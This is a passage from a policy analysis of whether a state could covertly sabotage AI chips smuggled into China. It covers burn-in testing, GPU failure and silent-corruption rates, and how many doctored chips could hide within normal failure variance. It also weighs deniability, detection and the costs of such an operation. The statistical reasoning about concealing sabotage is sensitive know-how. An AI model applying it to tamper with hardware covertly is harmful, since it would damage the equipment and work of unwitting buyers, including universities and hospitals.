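A buyer usually starts by checking that the model and serial numbers match the order and that each server detects all its GPUs. These checks are meant to catch fakes, missing parts and the wrong model. Serial numbers are weaker evidence on smuggled servers, because smugglers relabel goods. But experts sometimes inspect a broker's order. According to a news report that Epoch AI quotes, one $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly.

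The next step is a stress test, or burn-in, which runs the machine hard so that weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every new or repaired server must pass. Such tests often find mundane problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, mentions badly seated cables and machines listed in the wrong order. New hardware can be much less reliable. In *SIGMA* (2025), which concerns recently introduced AI accelerators, many training jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computing had begun, so the operators gave work only to machines that had passed a check.

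Some buyers also run a small training job whose correct result they already know, which can reveal a machine that seems to run normally but gives wrong answers. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) places this check after the manufacturer's own tests and the stress tests.

Buyers of smuggled chips can run the same tests, and some chips are tested before they leave the United States. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes a smuggler who drove around the western states with a GPU testing rig in a Prius. A smuggler with that equipment would probably detect a chip that was already dead.

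### Chips that die early

When a GPU fails during training, the whole job usually stops. The operators replace the server with a spare and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. The buyer loses only the work done since the last save. Wan and colleagues write that developers may save only every 30 minutes or so, but that ByteDance's system can save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent.

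A dead GPU rarely damages its neighbours, another machine can take over its work, and the half-trained model is safe in storage. This is the main difference from the machinery in the Iranian cases, where one bad power supply or pump could wreck many centrifuges. A gas company with a broken turbine also cannot send that turbine's work to another site.

Automatic recovery does not always work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, with 60 servers for training and three spares. After a failure, the software retried the job about every 11 minutes, but only a third of these series of retries succeeded. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job, so operators evidently learn which machines to avoid. At Nvidia, excluding failing hardware from the next restart made the average time between failures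 3.3 times longer, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025).

Failures waste a larger share of training time as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta got 95 to 97 percent useful training time from about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44 percent useful time. They raised this to 80 percent by restarting only the affected group of GPUs while the rest kept training. Extra failures from doctored chips could seriously disrupt training on a cluster of that size, but few buyers of smuggled chips are likely to have one.

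### Chips that run slowly

A slow GPU can do more harm than a dead one, because the job continues at the slow machine's pace and nobody may notice. In *Guard*, Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) found that slow machines at Amazon often passed burn-in, which mainly tests whether a machine works, not how fast it runs over weeks of real use. After Amazon began monitoring speed during training and retesting machines with realistic work, the variation in step time between runs fell from 20 percent to 1 percent.

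Chips doctored to run slowly would join training clusters that are often slow already. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024 and found that 42.5 percent were at least 10 percent slower than they should have been, and that the delays wasted 10.4 percent of GPU time. Software that divided the work unevenly was a more common cause than faulty machines, which were seldom responsible. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *GREYHOUND*, found slowdowns in 16 of 27 large jobs on a shared Alibaba cluster in July 2024, mostly because of network congestion. The average delay was about a third.

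All this would help a saboteur at first, because engineers would check the software and the network before suspecting the chips. But developers' tools for dealing with ordinary slowdowns work whatever the cause. They find the machine that is delaying the others, and operators can then remove it or, as Wu and colleagues propose, give it less work.

### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware gives a wrong result without raising an alarm. One wrong number can spread to every GPU at the next exchange of results and end up in the model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training small models. Some errors behaved like harmless noise, while others caused sudden jumps in the model's measured error or lasting changes to the model. Redoing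 the latest training step when something looked wrong limited the harm. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times bigger.

Such faults occur naturally, but rarely. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored ByteDance jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, equal to 10,000 GPUs running for nearly five months. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures. The monitoring slowed training by 0.86 percent. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

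Acceptance tests miss many of these chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance that computed wrongly. Burn-in caught 25 percent of the cases before the chips went into use, and 40 percent appeared only around a year later. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, and the tests caught two. All eight had already passed one round of testing, so they were a hard sample. An earlier ByteDance estimate put the detection rate at about 70 percent.

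Developers therefore rely on comparing results. Two sound GPUs that do the same calculation in the same order should give identical answers, so operators can repeat a step on two groups of machines and see where the results differ. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour once they have isolated the suspect group, and that they identify the bad GPU afterwards. Meta had more trouble tracing 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. Salpekar and colleagues report that the investigations took from several hours to several days.

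The wasted time may be the most a saboteur could count on. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks hunting for a software bug before they suspect the hardware. Lasting damage to a model is less certain. A large error tends to show in the training metrics, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A small error can go unnoticed among the normal fluctuations of training, but it may also make little difference to the finished model. Some errors might be both hard to detect and harmful. The ByteDance and Meta figures come from accidental faults, so they don't rule out a skilled engineer producing such an error on purpose.

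A laboratory that runs simulations on a few servers may be more vulnerable to doctored chips than ByteDance. It has fewer machines to compare and probably no team that looks for chip faults.

### How much computing power China could lose

A rough estimate multiplies the smuggled share of national capacity (*s*) by the doctored share of smuggled chips (*d*) and the share of performance that each doctored chip loses (*p*):

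loss = *s* × *d* × *p*

Multiplying one-third, 5 percent and 100 percent gives about 1.7 percent. Epoch's low and high figures for smuggling would give roughly 1 and 3 percent.

Doctoring 5 percent of the smuggled chips would be a very large operation. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 466,000 physical chips by the end of 2025, so 5 percent is about 23,000 chips, or 2,900 servers with eight GPUs each. That is more than three times the number of GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper. The servers would cost around $600 million at the prices in the Super Micro case. Yet at their 2025 pace, smugglers would bring in that much computing power in less than four weeks.

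The formula gives a true upper bound only if a bad chip deprives the buyer of no more than its own computing power. A fault that holds up other machines can waste much more. Suppose 5 percent of smuggled servers are doctored to run 20 percent slow, and buyers mix them in with good ones. A job on 512 GPUs uses 64 servers, and the chance that at least one is doctored is 96 percent (1 − 0.95^64). Nearly every job of that size on smuggled servers would then run 20 percent slow.

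| What happens to 5% of smuggled chips | Loss of national computing power |
|---|---|
| They are dead | 1.7% |
| They run 20% slow, and buyers use them separately | 0.3% |
| They run 20% slow and hold up jobs of 512 GPUs | 6.4% until buyers find them |
| They are dead and scattered among eight-GPU servers | 11% until buyers regroup the good GPUs |
| They are dead, but smuggled chips are only a fifth of capacity | 1.0% |

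The figure is 11 percent because operators normally withdraw a whole server when one of its GPUs dies. If 5 percent of GPUs were bad and scattered at random, about a third of the servers would have at least one bad GPU. Buyers could recover most of this loss by moving good GPUs into complete servers. Gamers Nexus found repair shops in China that already salvage parts from dead restricted GPUs.

The problem is worse in newer systems that tightly connect as many as 72 GPUs. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if 0.1 percent of the GPUs in such a system fail, a large job can lose nearly 10 percent of its speed. The paper's remedy lets a group keep working without its failed GPUs. In simulation, it cut the loss to 3 percent, or below 1 percent if the surviving GPUs could draw extra power. Most smuggled chips seem to be shipped in eight-GPU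 servers, where one failure idles fewer other GPUs.

Stoppages alone would waste little of the buyer's computing time over a year. If 500 doctored GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 each stopped the job once, and each stoppage wasted 15 minutes, the buyer would lose 125 hours, or 1.4 percent of a year. Fifteen minutes is two to three times the loss per stoppage that Meta's figures for 32,000 GPUs imply. If all 500 failed in the same month, the buyer would lose 17 percent of that month, but so many failures would be hard to attribute to chance.

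If one buyer got all the doctored chips, the direct national loss would stay the same, but that buyer would bear all of it. A developer whose 50,000 GPUs included all 23,000 doctored ones would lose nearly half its capacity. It would also have fewer sound machines to compare with the bad ones.

Testing, resale and more legal supply would also reduce the loss. Testing lets the buyer remove bad machines before they hold up good ones, and perhaps get replacements from the dealer. Resale gives more people a chance to test the chips, and it tends to scatter the bad ones among small users whose failures affect nobody else. More legal supply would shrink the smuggled share. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American controls had loosened on paper, but it was unsure how much this would change legal shipments.

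### Why the saboteur could not choose the buyer

A saboteur would presumably want the bad chips to reach a weapons laboratory or a leading AI developer, but could seldom arrange it. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through resellers and brokers in China's grey market, many of whom deal in small lots. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the Wall Street Journal found many sellers who handled only dozens a month. At 250 chips an order, 23,000 doctored chips would go out in more than 90 orders. Gamers Nexus needed a chain of introductions in several cities to follow the trade from smuggler to user.

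An agency could do better by tampering with one large order whose customer it knew. But the customer might resell the servers when a newer model came out, and a fault that took a year to appear would then affect whoever owned them by that time.

The Mossad avoided this problem with its pagers by deterring every customer except Hezbollah. A GPU dealer who did the same would stand out, because demand is high all over China and buyers can easily compare prices.

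## Whether counterfeit and refurbished GPUs would provide deniability

China's trade in used, repaired and fake GPUs would give a saboteur some cover, but mostly for small numbers of older chips. When a chip from this market fails, the buyer can blame wear, a bad repair or a dishonest broker before suspecting a foreign intelligence agency. The FBI used a similar cover when it made altered goods look as if they had been damaged in transit. But most smuggled computing power seems to arrive in new servers from well-known makers, which have fewer innocent reasons to fail.

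### The repair trade

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so independent shops do the work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) counts about a dozen. One was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, mostly H100s and their predecessor, the A100. It tested its repairs in a room with space for 256 servers. A second firm could repair 200 a month. Together they could repair about 8,400 chips a year, less than 2 percent of the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

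The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Such shops replace fans and broken parts and find faults in circuit boards and memory. Gamers Nexus also found technicians who take the processor off a dead board and use it to build, by hand, a card with more memory than Nvidia's own version.

Used machines also come from abroad. Li's *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* describes a surge of retired AI systems after Beijing's crackdown on Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that Chinese firms strip these machines and rebuild them to run trained AI models, and that data centres buy the refurbished boards "even as reliability declines".

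Buyers have since become more desperate. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of an A100 server roughly tripled in the months after late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. Someone who pays triple for a machine that old will probably tolerate a few faults, and a technician who finds signs of earlier work on a board will probably blame whoever repaired it last.

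### Fake gaming cards, genuine servers

Fakes are common among gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams* describes a supposed RTX 4080 that contained a weaker laptop chip and fake memory. The same site's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a card whose chip was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030. Other dealers sell worn cards as new, and Chinese police made 22 arrests in one such case, according to the site's *Fake 'New' GPU Operation in China Leads to 22 Arrests*.

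No comparable case of a fake H100 or A100 server seems to have become public. The closest is the warehouse of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, but those were allegedly meant to fool American inspectors, not Chinese buyers. Some buyers may have kept quiet about being cheated. Still, a server is much harder to fake than a $222 graphics card, because the customer will switch it on and expect eight working GPUs.

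The servers on record are ordinary branded machines. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese tax invoices show Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025 for $92 million, or about $300,000 each. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* mentions advertisements on Chinese social media showing boxed server racks with Supermicro and ASUS logos.

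The two markets overlap at the cheaper end. In one tender, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s, a data-centre model, and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). A university that buys gaming cards for AI work has some reason to worry about fakes.

Counterfeits would give a saboteur less cover than repairs would. The known fakes are crude, and a technician who opens the card can spot them. If a technician opened a doctored H100 and found a genuine Nvidia chip, they would rule out counterfeiters.

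### Blaming the broker

The broker is the obvious person to blame for a bad chip. Liu reports in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that the appliance maker with the $120 million order bought through a broker in Malaysia. If those servers had failed, the company would probably have complained to the broker. Smaller buyers may have nobody to complain to. TechPowerUp quotes a customer whose sellers said "straight up that there will be no warranty or support".

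Mark Fitzpatrick, the former State Department official, made the same point about Iran's suppliers, telling MacVicar and colleagues that on a black market "you don't know exactly who you are dealing with". He called such sabotage a way to stop a programme "without fingerprints".

But blaming the broker protects the agency better than the operation. A buyer who thinks the broker cheated him will stop buying from him, so the agency loses its channel even if no one suspects its involvement. An honest broker may also ask his own supplier what went wrong, which would bring the questions a step closer to the agency.

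### How often GPUs fail anyway

Whether extra failures would stand out depends on how often ordinary GPUs fail. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days. (The paper calls this 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions, but its counts give 35.3 percent.) At that rate, faulty GPUs would cause about 1,000 interruptions a year, or 6 for every 100 GPUs. Including faults in the GPUs' main memory raises the figure to 9.

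Newer figures from Meta are much lower. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and attributed 7.4 percent of them to faulty GPU computation. If each server held eight GPUs, faulty computation caused less than one interruption a year per 100 GPUs, or about three with memory faults included. They credit the low rate to earlier fixes and the "aggressive isolation" of malfunctioning GPUs.

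One bad machine can interrupt a job many times, so the number of interruptions is not the number of dead GPUs. But failure rates differ even when operators count similar things. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares two Meta clusters with the same design and type of GPU. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.34, perhaps because the first did heavier work. Within about a year, the first cluster's rate also varied between roughly 2.5 and 17.5. Some of the increases came from a faulty driver or a few bad network links. Others appeared when engineers added a new check that detected faults that had probably been there all along.

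Error rates also depend on the type of GPU. Memory errors are about 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data. But *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that memory on a university's A40s and A100s was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware.

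Other sources report much higher failure rates. IBM reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Chinese industry sources in the repair story said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before needing repair, which would mean 20 to 50 repairs a year for every 100 GPUs. Some of these sources may sell repairs, so they would have an interest in saying that GPUs wear out. Some of the chips they described had also run around the clock for years.

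Repaired machines may be even worse. The operators of a Chinese cluster with thousands of GPUs found that machines that had failed were more likely to fail again, even after repair, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). They kept such machines out of large training jobs.

### Whether the extra failures would show

If a saboteur doctored 1 percent of a buyer's 16,384 smuggled GPUs and all of those failed within a year, they would add 164 failures. If the buyer would normally see 1,000 failures a year, the total would usually vary by chance by no more than about 63 (twice the square root of 1,000), so 164 more would stand out. At Meta's newer rate for faulty GPU computation, the buyer would normally see only about 130 failures, and the doctored chips would more than double that number.

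But the buyer can notice the increase only if it knows the normal failure rate. With 1,000 expected failures, it would have to know that rate to within about 8 percent to be reasonably sure that 164 more were not bad luck. The failure rates of Meta's two clusters differed by a factor of almost three. A Chinese buyer with a mixture of new, used and repaired GPUs from several dealers could hardly estimate its normal rate more precisely.

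The table shows how many extra failures could pass as normal in a year if the base rate is 6 percent, GPUs fail independently, and anything within two standard deviations counts as normal.

| GPUs owned | Normal failures | Uncertainty about the normal rate | Extra failures that could pass as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | none | 8 (3% of GPUs) |
| 250 | 15 | 50% | 17 (7%) |
| 16,384 | 1,000 | none | 63 (0.4%) |
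| 16,384 | 1,000 | 20% | 405 (2.5%) |
| 16,384 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 (6%) |

A small buyer would probably miss a doctored 1 percent even if it knew the normal rate exactly, because that is only two or three chips. Small buyers may also watch their machines less closely. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error on the university's system that lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

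### Why well-hidden damage is small

Even the losses in the last row of the table would not do China much harm. If every buyer of smuggled chips lost an extra 6 percent of them in a year, China would end the year with about 2 percent less AI computing power, since smugglers supply about a third of the total. Repairs would recover some of the loss.

In the 1 percent case, the bill would be even smaller, at about $460,000, if shops could repair all 164 chips for $2,800 each. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that C4ADS found universities paying, the whole fleet would have cost about $490 million. If none of the 164 chips could be repaired, the loss would be around $5 million, or 1 percent of that.

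Chips that run slowly or give wrong answers can do more harm than dead ones, but the harm is similarly limited. Wan and colleagues prioritize removing suspect machines quickly over finding the exact fault. The engineers may therefore never look for the cause, which helps a saboteur, but the doctored chip can no longer slow or corrupt the job once it has been removed.

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the best real-world test of how far damage can exceed the normal failure rate before people notice. Stuxnet was a computer worm, not doctored hardware, but the statistical problem was the same. At the normal failure rate of up to 10 percent a year, about 170 of the nearly 8,700 centrifuges should have broken between mid-November 2009 and late January 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from inspectors'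 reports that Iran lost around 1,000 over roughly that period.

Centrifuge damage at six times the normal rate showed outsiders that something unusual had happened, but it did not by itself prove sabotage. Albright and colleagues also considered whether a batch of centrifuges had been badly made. The evidence for an attack came from the worm's code, which contained a motor speed almost identical to that of Iran's centrifuges. They thought the attackers might have accepted limited damage to make the worm harder to detect. A later report by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had not delayed Iran's accumulation of low-enriched uranium.

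### What could give the saboteur away

Accidental failures have many causes. The GPU faults in Meta's Llama 3 job fell into six categories, including memory faults and overheating. If 164 GPUs failed in the same way, an engineer might notice the pattern even if the total looked normal. A saboteur could avoid this by using many different flaws, but each would take separate work and add a risk of discovery.

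Large buyers may have to use several dealers. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) reports that no single supplier could provide 128 H100 servers for rent in one cluster. Buying from several dealers gives the saboteur limited cover. A mixed fleet has no obvious normal failure rate, but its owner can compare one dealer's machines with another's, which would make a bad batch easier to find.

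A repair shop that sees 500 chips a month might notice the same odd fault in GPUs from unconnected owners, none of whom could have seen the pattern alone.

A suspicious buyer would next have the chip examined in a laboratory. China has many chip engineers and plenty of genuine Nvidia hardware for comparison. The engineers could still find it very difficult to detect a tiny change in a modern processor, and an accidental defect might explain whatever they found. But examination gets easier with each failed chip, because they can look for what the failures have in common.

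Investigators could then use serial numbers to help trace the seller. Smugglers cover or swap labels, but software can usually read identifying numbers from the GPU itself. The makers' sales records might show who first bought the machine, as they did for the vacuum pumps that inspectors traced to Los Alamos. Nvidia and the server makers would have little reason to give Beijing those records, though an employee might leak them.

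Nvidia could also expose the operation. The company has seen many failed GPUs from customers around the world, so its engineers could probably tell whether a fault was familiar. If Nvidia had not taken part, it would want to show that its products were sound, and might point out that somebody had altered them. If it had taken part, some of its employees would know, and any of them could talk. A journalist made Operation Merlin public, and retired FBI agents eventually described Intering publicly. A leak would also prompt buyers to re-examine old failures they had blamed on bad luck.

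### The problem with new servers

A saboteur who wanted to reduce China's computing power would choose new servers, because they provide most of it. An A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, and B200s and B300s are faster still. But sabotaging a new server would give up most of the deniability that the used market offers, because a new server has no previous owner or history of repairs, and its buyer will not expect it to be worn out.

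Pan, Mo and Chen reported in April 2026 that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China. A buyer might not investigate a dead A100 from a repair shop but would probably look closely at a failed machine at that price. Thousands of companies elsewhere run identical servers with the maker's support, so a fault that appeared only in smuggled ones would be hard to explain as a design flaw.

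Some excuses would remain. A broker could still be blamed for rough handling or swapped parts. Genuine chips also sometimes fail in use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can expose hidden defects in weak chips that would have passed the factory's tests. A few early failures in new servers would therefore not prove sabotage, but a saboteur who relied on this excuse could tamper with only a few chips.

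### When the buyer suspects sabotage anyway

These excuses work only if the buyer is willing to believe them, and some governments suspect sabotage where there is none. Russia's Phobos-Grunt probe, launched toward a moon of Mars in November 2011, got stuck in Earth orbit. Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the Russian space agency, hinted at foreign interference and later said that the probe's chips might have been counterfeit, according to UPI's *Counterfeit chips possible in mission fail* (2012). Russian officials also blamed an American radar station. The agency's own investigation found that Russian engineers had used parts unfit for space and had not tested them properly, according to Friedman (2012), in *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released*.

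Chinese officials already distrust Nvidia's chips. Gamers Nexus reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China called some American GPUs a security risk and asked about "backdoors", hidden features that would let outsiders in. If Beijing learned of a single doctored server, it might blame the United States for thousands of GPUs that had worn out. Beijing might not believe even a truthful denial, because Washington could not prove that nobody had tampered with a machine that had passed through a smuggler's warehouse.

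## The case for and against doing this to AI chips

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to tamper with the AI chips that smugglers take to China, and there is no public evidence that any state has done it. That is weak evidence against secret plans, since Operation Intering stayed out of the press for about forty years. The idea is mostly an analogy with the operations of the 1980s. Because nobody has had to defend it in public, most of the arguments for and against it come from debates about other subjects.

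### Who has come close to proposing it

Zach Dorfman came close to proposing this in his Politico article on Intering. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, he wrote that schemes to evade sanctions "offer opportunities for U.S. intelligence, too", including secret sabotage. His present-day example was Russia, which has reportedly imported washing machines and refrigerators for the chips inside them.

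*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most prominent argument for sabotage in AI policy. The paper argues that a state close to building AI far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept or lost control of the system. The rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait, and because every government can foresee this, all should be deterred from racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

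"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks, from spying through covert and then open sabotage to missile strikes on data centres. The covert sabotage includes "cyberattacks causing GPUs to fail more often". The paper also mentions insiders tampering with chip factories, and notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But it doesn't suggest selling anyone a doctored chip. It recommends nearly the reverse, stopping smuggling and tracking where the chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states.

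Doctored chips would also be a poor deterrent of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a doctored chip works best on a buyer who suspects nothing. They also want attacks to hit dangerous projects and spare ordinary AI services, but a saboteur can't choose where a chip goes once it enters the grey market. Finally, a state that threatens to stop a rival at the last moment must be able to do it, and a loss of one or two percent of the rival's national computing power would not be enough.

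Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in their reply to the paper, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that even better-aimed attacks would probably fail. Kellerman objects in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the paper's plans for tracking chips and disabling them remotely would give the United States enormous power, and he expects other countries to resist.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) go further towards offence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that any national AI project should be part of a counterintelligence effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". They published the report with passages blacked out, so they may have had specific methods in mind. Most of the visible text is about defending American data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also takes the defender's perspective,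 and lists protection against covert state sabotage as an open research question.

Even Congress's strongest opponents of the chip trade have publicly asked for measures other than supplying defective chips. "No American AI chips to China," Representative Brian Mast said after the first Super Micro charges, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). The bills before Congress at the time would have banned exports or required location tracking.

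### What it would have going for it

The best argument for sabotaging smuggled AI chips is that it would target people who break export law. Only companies that bought GPUs from smugglers, rather than from Nvidia, would risk getting defective ones. This is fairer than a broad ban, which also stops harmless sales. But "illicit buyer" is an American description, since the person who ends up with a doctored server may have bought it openly and legally from a shop in China.

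Low cost is another attraction. Kellerman calls the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls "chronically underfunded", and it can't inspect every shipment. An agency that doctors chips needs only one good channel to the buyers, and if it also runs the seller, the buyers pay for the chips.

An agency that can reach a shipment can often seize it, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Suppose officials find 100 smuggled servers in a warehouse. If they seize them, the buyer loses all 100. If they doctor 20 and let the shipment go, the buyer can still use the other 80 in China, and each doctored server would have to deprive the buyer of five servers' worth of computing to do as much harm. That might happen for a while if the faulty machines delayed the good ones, but it would be unlikely to last. Doctoring makes more sense for goods that are already beyond the reach of a friendly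 government, or for an agency that mainly wants to learn who the buyers are.

Supporters could also argue that fear of sabotage would make smuggled chips less attractive. Schneier (2024), in *Israel's Pager Attacks Have Changed the World*, thought destroying Hezbollah's trust in its own equipment was very likely one of Israel's main aims. Similar distrust might lower what Chinese companies would pay a smuggler. But they would have to hear about the sabotage first, and the United States would gain little if they then turned to Huawei or a rented data centre in Malaysia.

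### Harm to bystanders

C4ADS identified universities among the buyers, so a doctored server could end up in a physics department. A hospital could also buy it second-hand. Old servers move between countries, so it could even leave China and reach a buyer in India or Indonesia who has broken no American rule.

A defender of the idea could fairly reply that most of those universities had official or military ties, and that a dead GPU is far less dangerous than a bomb. For most users, it means lost work and a repair bill. A chip that gives wrong answers is more worrying, because a hospital might act on them. An agency could reduce that risk by using only flaws that stop the machine, but buyers find those soonest.

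### Trust in American chips

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that there were no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

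The regulator does not seem to have produced a tampered chip. American politicians and researchers had been openly discussing trackers and remote shutdown for months, and that was enough to prompt the accusation. Beijing may have been less frightened than it sounded, because it also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and the accusation gave them a reason. But if talk alone could cause this much trouble, a tampered server displayed in Beijing would cause far more, and a denial from Nvidia would not repair the damage.

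The part about tracking also looks less far-fetched now. Nvidia has confirmed that its chips can collect and transmit location data, according to Kellerman. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said that companies renting out AI computing outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tracking software that customers know about is very different from a hidden flaw, but a suspicious government may not see it that way.

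The sales Nvidia could lose are large compared with the damage defective chips could do. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, even though it had stopped selling licensed H200s there. If the scheme were exposed and Nvidia lost slightly more than three weeks of these sales, the loss would exceed the value of 5 percent of all the smuggled chips, about $600 million. Customers elsewhere matter more because they buy far more chips, and they could also start to wonder whether theirs are defective.

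Washington could say that it had doctored only smuggled chips and that anyone who bought from Nvidia was safe. Customers would have no way to check this, so some would doubt it.

### Whether Nvidia would help

Nvidia would be unlikely to volunteer for sabotage, since it has been keen to distance itself even from tracking. When the trackers hidden in server shipments came to light in 2025, the company said that it did not install tracking devices in its products, according to Wccftech's *The U.S. Is Reportedly Adding Location Tracking Mechanisms to AI Server Shipments* (2025).

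Helping could also put Nvidia in legal danger. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), writing about the pager attack, warned companies that cooperation that is legal or even required in one country may be illegal in another. Nvidia has staff in China whom the police could question or arrest.

An agency might act without Nvidia's help by altering the server around the chip, much as officials put trackers inside some Dell and Super Micro machines. Nvidia wouldn't have to decide whether to take part, but customers would still blame it because its name would be on the part that failed.

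### Pushing China towards its own chips

Kellerman argues that American control over chips is valuable only while American companies dominate chip design, and that using this control encourages others to escape it. He notes that the European Union has committed €43 billion to raise its share of world chip production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, although forecasts put that share at only 11.7 percent.

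This objection is weaker than it sounds in China's case. The Chinese government already has a very strong reason to build its own chips, because the United States refuses to sell it the best ones. Sabotage would only add to that reason. It might change more minds among private Chinese developers, who still prefer Nvidia's products, and among America's allies, who have so far had little cause to fear the hardware they buy.

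### Retaliation

Many critical components of American data centres come mostly or only from China, according to Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article about Harris and Harris's findings. Harris and Harris think that China could use many of these components for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

China would find this kind of sabotage easier than the United States would, because it could tamper with ordinary exports to American companies, while an American saboteur has to find a way into a smuggling network. "If Israel can do this, China can do it too," Representative Seth Moulton said after the pager attack, as Martin, Flatley and Newman reported.

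The most serious objection seems to be that an American operation, if discovered, would give Beijing both an excuse and a precedent for similar attacks. The United States could lose much more from such an exchange than it could gain from doctored chips. China may attack anyway, in which case American restraint would gain nothing. A former senior American intelligence official told Martin and colleagues that the pager attack was only the most dramatic of several supply-chain attacks under way, and Harris and Harris imagine China stealing an American laboratory's work and then quietly sabotaging the laboratory. But Beijing has a reason to hold back, because Chinese exporters have a good deal to lose if foreigners stop trusting their products.

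### Losing sight of the trade

Officials who can watch a smuggling route learn who is buying and how the goods travel. The hidden trackers were meant to help with this, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

Sabotage puts such a source at risk, because a buyer who opens a failed server to find the fault may also find the tracker. Intering shows that an agency can watch buyers and supply them with sabotaged goods through the same seller for some years. But Chinese resellers have reportedly learned to look for trackers and remove them, so surveillance may already be getting harder.

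### American law

An American president would probably have to sign a finding before doing this. A finding is a written statement that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. A finding can't authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or an American statute, and it must state whether outsiders, such as a chip company, will play a significant part.

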